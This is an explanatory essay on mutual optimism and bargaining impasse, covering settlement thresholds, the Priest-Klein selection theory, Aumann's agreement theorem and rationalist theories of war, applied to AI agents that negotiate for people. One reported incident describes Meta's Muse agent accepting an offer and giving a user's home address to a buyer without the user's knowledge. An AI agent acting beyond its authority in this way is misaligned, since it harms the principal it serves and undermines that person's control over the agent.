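# Mutual optimism and bargaining failure between negotiating AI agents

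## What is mutual optimism, and what does a failed negotiation cost?

Mutual optimism occurs when the two sides of a dispute rate their own chances of winning so highly that their estimates add up to more than 100%. Economists who study litigation use it to explain why some disputes go to trial even though settling would save both sides money. Language-model agents now buy, sell and bargain for people and companies, and they too may have to judge their own side's prospects before deciding what to accept.

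Suppose one firm, the plaintiff, sues another for $100,000. Both accept the figure and disagree only about who is in the right, so the court will award all of it or nothing. The plaintiff and the defendant each put their own chance of winning at 70%. Exactly one of them will win, so the two chances must add up to 100%, but their estimates add up to 140%. At least one estimate is too high, and both may be, since a neutral lawyer might give each side a 50% chance.

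Suppose too that a trial would cost each firm $10,000 in fees, win or lose, and that each firm cares only about how much money it expects to gain or lose on average. The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in 70% of $100,000 minus its fees, or $60,000, so it turns down anything less. That sum is its *reservation value*, the worst deal a party would accept instead of walking away. The defendant sees a 30% chance of losing $100,000, so with its own fees it expects to lose $40,000 and will pay no more than that to settle. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Here it is empty because the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, so the talks end without a deal, which is called an *impasse*.

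If both firms adopt the neutral lawyer's estimate, the plaintiff's reservation value drops to $40,000, the defendant's rises to $60,000, and any payment in between suits both. The *surplus*, which is the two sides' combined gain from a deal compared with no deal, is $20,000, the sum of their legal fees. It was also $20,000 when they disagreed, because the $100,000 stays with one firm or the other whoever wins, while the fees are lost to both. A milder disagreement would not have prevented a deal, since the saving on fees leaves room for their forecasts to differ somewhat.

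One verdict cannot show whether the plaintiff's 70% estimate was right, because a side with a 70% chance still loses three times in ten and a side with a 50% chance wins half the time. Only a record of many cases can show *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the two firms fought a hundred such cases and each gave itself a 70% chance in every one, they would expect 140 wins between them, but there would be only 100. At least one firm would therefore show *overconfidence*, meaning that it stated a higher chance of winning than its record supports.

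The losses from real impasses go beyond the parties' own fees. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 2012) lists public as well as private spending on civil lawsuits, the cost of labor unrest, and the "psychic and pecuniary wounds of domestic strife". Litigants have little reason to save the public money, because neither pays the whole cost of the court. Disputes between states can also hurt outsiders. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021) gives the example of the gas disputes between Russia and Ukraine, which often interrupted transit or supply.

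### When is a missing deal a failure?

Some negotiations end without a deal because no deal was worth making. If a seller would rather keep an old bicycle than take less than $80, and a buyer would pay no more than $50, they lose nothing by parting without a sale. An unsold item is therefore not necessarily a sign of failed bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market in which agents built on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals. Some of the unsold items may have been missed chances, while others may have been things that no colleague wanted at the owner's price, and the number of deals doesn't show how many there were of each.

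An impasse is a bargaining failure when a deal would have left both sides better off. Experimenters can identify such failures by fixing what each side gets if the talks break down. Colzani and Santos-Pinto did this with 190 people at the University of Lausanne. Half the participants first took an easy general-knowledge quiz, and half took a hard one. People who find a quiz easy tend to think they beat the others, forgetting that the others found it easy too, and people who struggle tend to make the opposite mistake. The easy quiz thus produced overconfident bargainers and the hard quiz underconfident ones. The experimenters then paired the participants at random and gave each pair money to divide, 39 Swiss francs if the two had ranked well on average and 20 if they had not. Each participant learned whether they had done better or worse than their partner. The pair had ten minutes to exchange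 proposals, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

Almost any split would have been better than no deal, yet 15% of the pairs who had taken the easy quiz failed to agree, compared with 4% of those who had taken the hard one. With 95 pairs in all, that is about seven failures against two, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The failures after the easy quiz all came from pairs dividing the smaller sum, 28% of whom reached no agreement. Pairs dividing the larger sum always agreed, mostly on equal halves. Overconfident participants thought they deserved more of either sum, and were reluctant to concede when the sum was small. Walking away was worth zero to everybody, so their optimism worked by changing what they thought was fair, whereas in the lawsuit it causes failure by changing the reservation values themselves.

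A deal that comes late can waste surplus too. Litigants who settle on the morning of the trial have already paid most of their lawyers' fees. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the cost of delay among language models. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba act as buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, where only the buyer had certain information about demand. Nearly all ended in agreement, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical solution. Each extra round reduced the contract's value, and the delay wasted 21% to 34% of the surplus that the best possible deal would have produced.

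That loss depends on how much value each round of delay removes. Liang and Xu chose their delay penalty as a stress test, and software can exchange offers in seconds, so in practice a few more rounds may lose almost no value. Their strongest models also took more rounds than their weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and reached more efficient contracts, which suggests that part of the delay was useful search. The strongest models never accepted a contract that lost money for one party, but the weakest did so in 19.2% of negotiations, and a count of agreements would record those contracts as successes.

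The $100,000 lawsuit is harder to classify. By the firms' own estimates, no settlement was possible, and each could sincerely say that it had nothing to gain from more talks. But by the neutral estimate, they wasted $20,000 by not settling. The neutral estimate determines whether this was mutual optimism, because a deal was possible if both sides would have preferred it given an accurate forecast. A researcher testing human or AI negotiators who asks each side only for its reservation value and finds no overlap will classify the impasse as unavoidable. To recognise mutual optimism, the researcher also needs an independent estimate of who would have won.

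### Overconfidence and self-serving bias

Two errors can push a side's estimate up to 70%. One is overconfidence in one's own skill or answers. People overestimate how well they have done, rank themselves too high relative to others, and trust the precision of their guesses too much. A lawyer who wrongly thinks she is the best advocate in the city is overconfident. The other error is a *self-serving bias*, the habit of reading the same facts as more favourable to one's own side than a neutral reader would. A lawyer has this bias if she finds that a disputed clause plainly supports her client but would have found the opposite if the other firm had hired her.

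Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking one person questions with known answers and comparing the person's stated confidence with their score. This requires no opponent or dispute. To measure self-serving bias, researchers give two groups the same case file and assign them to opposite sides. If people on the plaintiff's side predict a higher award than people on the defendant's side, the difference cannot come from the file.

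In the original version of *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein review experiments that they and their colleagues ran on this second error. They conclude that a self-serving bias in judgments of fairness causes impasse, that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively, and that correcting it leads to fewer impasses. They also report the bias outside the laboratory, in talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where it affected strikes.

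Testing a language model for overconfidence therefore doesn't establish whether it has a self-serving bias, or vice versa. A model might state well-calibrated probabilities on exam questions but read a case file too favorably to the plaintiff once a user has told it to represent that side. It might also be overconfident about its trivia answers but even-handed about a contract. An agent that bargains for somebody else has no money of its own at risk, so the form to look for is *role-induced bias*, a self-serving reading that comes from being assigned to one side, even without a personal stake.

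### Agents that bargain for people

Chatbots and AI agents run on the same kind of language model. A chatbot responds to a prompt, while an agent runs in a loop and can take further steps when the user is not looking (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). A negotiating agent is a model with a goal, private instructions and a way to communicate with the other side. It negotiates for a person or firm, called its *principal*.

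*Project Deal* is a simple example. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style to haggle. The answers became private instructions for the employee's agent. The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. One agent, looking for a bicycle, announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend, which a human haggler would probably have kept quiet. A seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they closed at $65.

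In a parallel run, a smaller Claude model represented the same seller and got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer. Across the experiment, employees rated the two models' deals equally fair, although the smaller model got worse prices. Principals may therefore be poor judges of how well their agents bargain, at least when they see only the result.

Consumer products have moved in the same direction. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for the user (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). However, users cannot yet fully delegate purchases. When OpenAI introduced its payment system for Dots in November, users had to approve each purchase, though the company expects people to hand over whole purchases later, within limits they set in advance (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI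 rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

Meta said its agent, Muse, could "negotiate" on users' behalf, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). Sataua reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer and gave his home address to the buyer, who arrived late at night. Companies also delegate bargaining. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu).

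In a sale like this, the value of walking away is fairly easy to state. Robb would have kept his keyboard, and a retailer can often turn to another supplier. Liang and Xu's prompts contained the payoff formulas and the relevant probabilities, so their models had to calculate but did not have to judge contested evidence. In a legal dispute, walking away means a trial, and its value depends on who will win. The principal can write a forecast into the agent's instructions or leave the model to form one from the file, and either way the forecast helps set the reservation value. If one agent starts from a 70% chance that the plaintiff will win and the other from a 70% chance that the defendant will, even skilled negotiators may find no settlement that both sets of instructions allow. Can two such agents miss a deal worth making because their forecasts conflict?

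## How far apart must two forecasts be before a dispute goes to trial?

Conflicting forecasts rule out a settlement only when the disagreement is worth more money than the trial would cost. The two firms in the example above were 40 percentage points apart on a $100,000 claim, a difference of $40,000, and settling would have saved only $20,000 in fees. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) credits the general rule to William Landes (1971), Richard Posner (1973) and John Gould (1973).

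### The settlement condition

Let J be the sum at stake, p the plaintiff's forecast that the plaintiff will win, and q the defendant's forecast of the same event. A trial costs the plaintiff a and the defendant b, or C in total. The plaintiff's minimum is then pJ − a and the defendant's maximum is qJ + b, so a bargaining range exists only if

pJ − a ≤ qJ + b

Collecting the costs on one side gives

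(p − q)J ≤ C, or p − q ≤ C/J

The difference p − q is the *forecast gap*. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 100% plus this gap, so any positive gap is mutual optimism. The largest gap that still leaves room for a deal is C/J. If J is $100,000 and a trial costs each side $15,000, C/J is 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

| Plaintiff's forecast of a plaintiff win | Defendant's forecast of a plaintiff win | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Width of bargaining range |
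|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | $55,000 | $65,000 | $10,000 |
| 70% | 30% | $55,000 | $45,000 | none |
| 90% | 90% | $75,000 | $105,000 | $30,000 |
| 40% | 60% | $25,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |

With forecasts of 70% and 50%, the parties are mutually optimistic, but they can still settle for anything between $55,000 and $65,000. The judgments they expect differ by $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 in fees they would save by settling. With forecasts of 70% and 30%, the difference is $40,000, so no settlement would leave both better off than they expect to be at trial.

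Whether a settlement range exists depends on the difference between the two forecasts, not on the accuracy of either one. If both sides say 90% when a neutral lawyer would say 50%, the defendant is likely to pay far too much, but the two can still settle because their forecasts agree. In the last row, each side expects to lose. This mutual pessimism makes the range $20,000 wider than the saving in fees, because the plaintiff will accept less and the defendant will pay more to avoid a trial.

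Yildiz points out in *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010) that an empty settlement range guarantees an impasse whatever the rules of the negotiation. Parties with a $1,000 range may still fail to settle because they bluff or haggle too hard, though Klerman and Lee note that models of this kind assume they will settle.

The parties can also disagree about how much a court would award. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a version by the economist Steven Shavell that compares expected awards. Suppose both sides give the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning, but the plaintiff expects a win to be worth $200,000 and the defendant expects $100,000. Their expected awards are $50,000 apart, which is more than the $30,000 they would spend on fees, so they will go to trial even though they agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning.

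### What moves the threshold

Cheaper trials lower the threshold. At $5,000 a side, a gap of just over 0.10 prevents a settlement, so if AI makes suing cheaper, smaller disagreements will end up in court. Higher stakes also lower the threshold. If the claim is for $1 million and the fees stay at $30,000, the threshold is 0.03, although in practice people spend more on bigger cases.

Only the costs that a settlement avoids count. Some plaintiffs hire a lawyer who takes a third of whatever they recover. Klerman and Lee point out that such a plaintiff pays the same percentage whether the money comes from a settlement or a verdict, so the fee gives no reason to settle.

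Risk aversion makes settlement easier. In this example, the plaintiff wins either everything or nothing at trial, and people who dislike gambles will give up some money to avoid one. With forecasts of 70% and 30%, the plaintiff would accept no less than $55,000 and the defendant would pay no more than $45,000. If each would give up $5,000 for certainty, they can settle at $50,000.

Some litigants who cannot settle agree to limit the range of possible awards before trial. They might decide that the defendant will pay at least $20,000 and at most $80,000, whatever the jury awards. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2010), whose work Yildiz reviews, showed that such "high-low" contracts can suit parties who are both optimistic and risk-averse, because each can still bet on its own forecast while risking less.

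Whether a dispute goes to trial also depends on how the court divides the money. Suppose the plaintiff is sure the judge will be 60% convinced of the defendant's liability, and the defendant is sure the figure will be 40%. If the judge awards everything to the side that is ahead, each side is certain of victory and the forecast gap is 1, the largest possible. If the judge instead awards a share of the claim equal to the degree of conviction, the plaintiff expects to receive $60,000 and the defendant expects to pay $40,000. The $30,000 saved in fees by settling is more than this $20,000 difference. Andreoni and Madoff (2007) found, in theory and in an experiment that Yildiz also describes, that winner-take-all rules magnify the effect of optimism and make settlement less likely.

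The rule on legal fees has a less obvious effect. In most of the United States each side pays its own lawyers regardless of the verdict, while in most of England and Canada the loser pays for both sides. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial*, compared ways of allocating these costs in a paper that came out in a journal the following year. Under a loser-pays rule that covers all trial costs, the plaintiff gains J with probability p and otherwise pays C. The defendant expects to pay J + C with probability q. A bargaining range then requires

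pJ − (1 − p)C ≤ q(J + C), or p − q ≤ C/(J + C)

If the loser pays both sides' fees, the threshold in the example falls from 0.30 to $30,000/$130,000, or about 0.23. Parties with forecasts of 65% and 40% would settle under the American rule, because the plaintiff wants at least $50,000 and the defendant will pay up to $55,000. When the loser pays, the plaintiff's minimum rises to $54,500 and the defendant's maximum drops to $52,000, so they go to trial. Each side thinks the other will probably have to pay the fees, which adds the fees to the amount they disagree about.

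Loser-pays rules also discourage weak claims. A plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning expects to make $5,000 from a trial under the American rule but to lose $4,000 if the loser pays, so under loser-pays they would do better to drop the case. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) cites some evidence for both effects. Snyder and Hughes found that a loser-pays rule made medical malpractice suits more likely to go to trial, among suits that plaintiffs hadn't dropped. Rennie (2012) found no significant difference in the lawsuits that people pursued in district courts with and without the rule, but this comparison doesn't directly test the settlement threshold.

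### How unbiased parties can end up in court

The settlement condition takes the two forecasts as given. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains where the forecasts come from without assuming bias. Each side estimates the facts of the case with random error that averages out to zero.

Suppose a driver has injured a cyclist, and the court will hold the driver liable if the car was going faster than 30 miles an hour. Both sides know this rule but not the car's speed. Each estimates the speed independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 miles an hour. The cyclist's lawyer estimates 30 and so sees a 50% chance of winning. The driver's lawyer estimates 25, one standard deviation lower, and gives the cyclist a 16% chance. The gap is 34 percentage points, enough for a trial if the threshold is 30 points.

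Now suppose the lawyers disagree by the same 5 miles an hour about a slower car. The cyclist's lawyer estimates 20 and the driver's lawyer 15. Their forecasts of a win for the cyclist are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap too small to justify a trial. If the estimates are 45 and 40, both lawyers are almost certain that the driver is liable, and they settle for close to the full claim. The cases that reach trial are close ones, because near the speed that makes the driver liable, a modest disagreement about the facts creates a large disagreement about who will win.

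If the parties estimate the facts accurately, only cases very near the line can produce a big enough gap, and about as many of those fall just above the line as just below it. This leads to the paper's famous prediction that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, even if they would have won 80% of all disputes. Changing the law doesn't alter this rate. If courts start holding drivers liable at 20 miles an hour, the parties settle the newly obvious cases and try the ones near 20. Priest and Klein expected a different rate only where one side has more at stake. A doctor who would lose both money and reputation has more reason to settle bad cases, so patients should win fewer than half of malpractice trials.

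Random errors cancel out across all disputes but not across those that go to trial, because pairs settle when their errors bring their forecasts together and go to court when their errors push them apart. With a threshold of 0.30, the two sides' estimates of their own chances average more than 65% in every tried case, even though exactly one side wins. Litigants at trial will therefore look overconfident even if nobody in the wider population is biased.

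Selection of this kind makes surveys of lawyers harder to interpret. In one that Vasserman and Yildiz describe, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with cases set for trial how likely they were to achieve a minimum goal they had set. Lawyers with at least ten years' experience put their chances at 63% on average, and 55% of them met their goal. Ordinary overconfidence may explain some of the gap, and some may arise because cases with more realistic lawyers had already settled.

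### Do plaintiffs win half of all trials?

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. Thirty-two years later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) formally proved that the plaintiffs' share of wins at trial approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink to zero, for almost any mix of disputes, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. They also examined a looser claim, that the win rate at trial is always closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute were tried. That claim is false for some mixes of disputes when the parties' estimates are less accurate.

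Nobody can observe the limit where forecasting errors reach zero, because no case would then go to trial. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to it, because only about 1% of cases went to trial and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Real litigants seem to make much bigger errors than the 50% prediction assumes.

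Most studies find plaintiff win rates other than 50%. The best support for the prediction that win rates approach 50% as fewer cases reach trial comes from Joel Waldfogel (1995), who found rates very near 50% where about a tenth of cases were tried and rates far from 50% where more were. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) fitted the whole model, including the share of cases tried, to six types of case, and it matched four of them. Gelbach (2016) showed that the settlement condition on its own is compatible with any rate of plaintiff wins.

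The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up well. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which medical experts read the files of malpractice claims, both those that had settled and those that had gone to trial. Only 10% of the claims involving a medical error reached trial, against 23% of the others. For a short period in thirteenth-century England, judges sent private criminal prosecutions to a jury even when the parties had settled. The juries convicted in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had. The weaker malpractice claims were therefore less likely to settle, as were the stronger criminal prosecutions, perhaps because the side that knew more about the facts was different in each setting. This makes the win rate at trial a poor guide to how optimistic the parties were.

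### When optimists agree at once

So far, each side has compared one settlement with one trial. Negotiators can also reject an offer and negotiate again later, and optimism about later negotiations has different effects from optimism about a verdict.

Ali (2006) gives a simple case. Two people have two rounds to divide a dollar, and chance decides who makes the offer in each round. Waiting for the second round shrinks the dollar to, say, 70 cents. If they fail to agree in that round, they get nothing, so whoever makes the last offer can take almost everything. Each is certain of making that offer and therefore expects 70 cents from waiting. No division of the dollar gives them both that much, so they wait and lose 30 cents.

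With a third round, the delay disappears. Each side is still sure it will make the final offer, but by then the dollar will be worth only 49 cents. Together they expect 98 cents from waiting, which is less than the dollar they could divide now, so they agree immediately. The same holds with more rounds. Yildiz proved in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) that if both sides will remain optimistic about their bargaining power for long enough, they settle at once.

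The reason is that the side making an offer can extract only what the two sides would lose by waiting another round. If both expect a lot from the future, they think they would lose little by waiting, so there is little to extract today. Being too hopeful about making tomorrow's offer then has little effect on what each side expects to gain. But at a final deadline the whole surplus is at stake, and optimism about making the last offer can keep both sides waiting for it. Yildiz calculates that they may lose nearly half the surplus while they wait.

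This theorem doesn't show that the firms with forecasts of 70% and 30% would settle, because it concerns disagreement about who will have more bargaining power in the talks, and the firms disagree about how a judge will rule. The verdict is worth $100,000 to the winner no matter how the talks have gone. Yildiz himself considers the one-shot settlement condition appropriate for optimism about a final court decision.

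### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimists may also wait because they expect events to prove them right, as Yildiz argued in a 2004 paper. A negotiator who believes her position is strong also believes new information will tend to confirm it. She expects her opponent to see that information, become more realistic and accept her terms. Her opponent expects the same of her, so both wait. They can know from the start roughly how long the wait will be.

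The two sides settle when learning becomes too slow to justify more delay, because each new round changes their minds less than the one before. Suppose their estimates of their own bargaining power add up to 150%, and each side holds its opinion as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier rounds. If each round of delay uses up 1% of the surplus, Yildiz's formulas put the agreement between the fifth and the twelfth round. The two sides will still be mutually optimistic then, with estimates that add up to between 123% and 133%, but neither will expect another round to change the other's mind by enough to be worth waiting for. Delay of this kind can use up about 17% of the surplus.

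Watanabe (2006), as summarised by Yildiz, applied the idea to medical malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. He estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96% and defendants put it at 30%, when the true figure was about 50%. That 66-point gap is more than twice the threshold in the example. If the litigants had learned nothing along the way, the model predicts that they would have either settled on the first day or gone to court. In fact, those who settled took an average of 7.4 quarters after filing, compared with 6.6 in the fitted model. Watanabe inferred the forecasts from the pattern of settlements rather than asking litigants for them, so they are only as reliable as his model.

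### Delay or impasse?

Vasserman and Yildiz used a simpler model to calculate when optimism only delays a settlement and when it prevents one. In the model, a judge will decide the case on a fixed date. Before then, decisive evidence, such as an internal memo or a surveillance tape, may turn up and show both sides what the verdict would be. Keeping the case open costs money every day, and the trial itself costs more.

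Suppose the $100,000 claim, with trial costs of $15,000 a side, also has combined running costs of $1,000 a month, split equally, and a 10% chance each month that the evidence appears. If the sides have equal bargaining power, they settle for about $100,000 when the evidence favors the plaintiff. If it favors the defendant, the plaintiff drops the case. Together, the two sides expect waiting another month to gain them $10,000 (10% of the claim) times the gap between their forecasts. This exceeds the $1,000 cost when the gap is more than 0.10.

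If the gap is below 0.10, the parties settle immediately. If it is between 0.10 and 0.30, they wait for the evidence and, if it never comes, settle on the day of the trial. If it is above 0.30, they can settle only if the evidence arrives, and otherwise they go to trial. The upper threshold is still C/J, but C now includes only the cost of the trial itself, because settling can't recover what the parties have already spent on the case.

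Forecasts of 70% and 50% now delay settlement, even though the one-shot calculation left a settlement range of $55,000 to $65,000. Together, the two sides expect to gain $2,000 a month by waiting, which costs them $1,000 a month. If the trial is two years away, they will wait about nine months on average and spend about $9,000 before settling. With forecasts of 70% and 30%, they would go to trial if nothing changed, but there is a better than 90% chance that the evidence will appear first. This may be one reason large disagreements end in trials less often than the settlement condition suggests.

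Unequal bargaining power changes when the parties settle. A strong plaintiff can demand part of the costs the defendant would save by settling, and those savings are largest when the trial is far off. Favourable evidence is therefore worth most early on, and even slightly optimistic parties may wait to settle until a fixed number of days before the trial, however distant it is. If the defendant is stronger, a distant trial date can instead lead to an immediate settlement.

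To shorten these delays, Vasserman and Yildiz recommend that courts hold discovery, when the parties must exchange evidence, early in a case, because parties who expect it have a reason to put off settling. They also find that a loser-pays rule leads to longer delays and more trials, because it raises the amount each side hopes to gain from the evidence.

Cases tend to settle late. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of Arizona civil cases by Williams (1983), in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the day itself. Their model predicts this pattern, but the pattern isn't strong evidence of optimism, because Kathryn Spier (1992) obtained a similar rush of settlements at the deadline from a model in which nobody is overoptimistic and one side knows something the other does not.

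## Can two rational parties both expect to win?

Two rational parties can both expect to win if each knows something the other doesn't. For example, a supplier suing a buyer over a contract may have an email that supports its case, while the buyer has an invoice that supports its own. Both can reasonably be optimistic until they see each other's documents. It is harder to explain why they would stay optimistic once they negotiate, because each then learns that the other side, which has its own evidence, also expects to win.

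### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two conditions together rule out this kind of disagreement. The parties must have a *common prior*, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their forecasts must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their forecasts and trust each other have common knowledge of them. If they also have a common prior, their forecasts must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence.

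To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the plaintiff gives itself a 70% chance of winning and the defendant gives the plaintiff 30%. The plaintiff's evidence sorts all the situations this common knowledge leaves open into groups. The plaintiff's chance is 70% within every group, so it is also 70% across all the situations. The defendant's evidence sorts the same situations into different groups, each with a 30% chance of a plaintiff win, so the chance across all of them is 30%. With a common prior, the probability of a plaintiff win across the same set of situations can't be both 70% and 30%.

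Aumann illustrates the result with a coin that may be biased to any degree. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. The person who saw heads now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the other puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but their forecasts will eventually match if they keep announcing their revised numbers.

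The same reasoning applies to the speeding car in Priest and Klein's model, where one lawyer estimates the car's speed at 30 miles an hour and the other at 25. If they exchange estimates and each accepts that the other's is as good as their own, their best guess becomes the average, 27.5. The average is also more precise than either estimate alone, and it implies a chance of about 24% that the car was going faster than 30. Both lawyers should adopt that figure, which eliminates the 34-point gap between their forecasts. Priest and Klein's litigants end up in court because they stick to their own estimates and learn nothing from the other side's refusal to settle.

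Two rational parties can disagree even when each knows the other's forecast. Aumann gives an example that can be retold as a lawsuit with four equally likely versions of the facts, A to D, in which the plaintiff wins under A or D. Suppose the truth is A. The plaintiff's evidence shows only whether the truth is one of A and B or one of C and D, so the plaintiff is left with A or B and estimates a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's evidence shows only whether the truth is D, so the defendant is left with A, B or C and puts the plaintiff's chance at one-third. Their estimates differ even though each side can work out the other's.

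The disagreement ends if they tell each other their estimates, even without sharing any evidence. When the defendant announces one-third, everyone can rule out D. A plaintiff whose evidence pointed to C or D would now know that the truth was C and that the case was lost. The plaintiff instead repeats 50%, so the defendant can rule out C as well and moves to 50%.

Mutual optimism can therefore last only if the two sides have different priors, or if at least one of them reasons incorrectly, hides its forecast, or isn't believed by the other. Aumann accepted that people who respect each other often disagree about probabilities. One explanation he offered is that each may suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as disregarding unpleasant information. A litigant who thinks the other side's lawyers have such a bias has no reason to move toward their forecast.

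Whether rational people can have different priors is disputed. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Yildiz's models of optimistic bargainers do not assume a common prior, so the bargainers can know each other's views and still disagree.

### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

Scholars of war have argued about this for decades. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He also concluded that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace better than an even balance. That fits his theory, since two countries are more likely to agree about who would win when one is much stronger.

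Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how rational leaders could both expect to win a war. If both are confident enough of victory, no peaceful deal will satisfy both, just as in the lawsuit. Blainey had attributed such optimism to national moods with no basis in fact. Fearon added that military analysts might also reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Neither explanation works for fully rational leaders, who can disagree only if they have different information.

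Private information isn't a complete explanation either. A rational leader knows that the other side has secrets too, and that an estimate made without them is unreliable. Both sides would gain by pooling what they know and agreeing on an estimate, because they could then find settlements that both prefer to war. Fearon argues that each side also wants good terms, and so has a reason to exaggerate or hide its strength. If a state could get better terms just by announcing that it would fight, every state would do so, and the other side would learn nothing from it.

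He finds this problem in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is closer to the lawsuit, because the two governments disagreed about who would win. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how far its own army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have avoided the war by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident. But the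 Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing war plans makes them less effective.

Fearon's other main explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which the parties can identify a deal that both prefer, but one would later have a reason to break it. A state that is losing power may attack a rising rival, even if the two agree completely about the odds, because nothing would hold the rival to its promises once it is stronger. This problem should affect lawsuits less, since courts enforce settlements.

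Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, went further and argued that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational states. They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree, and each must pay a small fee to play. A player who rolls a 4 beats half of all possible rolls and may be tempted to accept.

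But Bob wouldn't agree to bet with a 1, 2 or 3. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, so the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie, and she should refuse. Bob should refuse with a 4 for the same reason. Now only a 5 or a 6 is worth betting on, so a 5 can at best tie and is a losing bet too. That leaves the 6s, which can only tie with each other, and a tie doesn't cover the fee. Rational players therefore never bet, whatever they roll.

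Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for states. They assume that states have a common prior, that fighting is costly, that war requires both sides to stand firm, and that either side can always choose a peaceful settlement instead. Under these assumptions, the other side's willingness to fight is bad news about one's own chances, and at least one side will back out. The result also holds for leaders who sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if the two sides have different priors. Fey and Ramsay also show that a model of people who share a prior but process information badly can be rewritten as a model of flawless reasoners with different priors. A bias in how a lawyer reads a file can therefore have the same effect in the theory as a different prior.

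In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object to the assumption that either side can always choose peace, because it lets one state impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight. They show that if a satisfied state can always answer a rejected offer with another one, and war can't begin without its consent, it never concedes anything and its rival has to live with terms that are worse for it than war. In their preferred model, a state makes one offer without knowing how strong its opponent is. If it thinks the opponent is probably weak, it makes a low offer and accepts the risk that the opponent is strong and will fight.

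Fey and Ramsay had already criticised models like this one, arguing that an opponent who rejects the low offer reveals its strength. The first state is then no longer optimistic and would like to raise its offer, but the rules of the game don't allow it. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a rejection may only partly reveal the opponent's strength. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%, and war costs each side a tenth of what is at stake. The first state does best to begin with an offer that only the weakest opponent would accept. If the opponent refuses, the first state still does better with a middling offer, which the strongest opponent would reject, than with one that guarantees peace.

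In their rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay dispute the definition of mutual optimism. They argue that the state making the offer is optimistic that the other will accept it, which is different from expecting to do well in a war. Only one side has private information in that model, so they think it can show only one-sided optimism. They then drop their own assumption that war needs two willing parties and find that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are there but either can turn it on alone.

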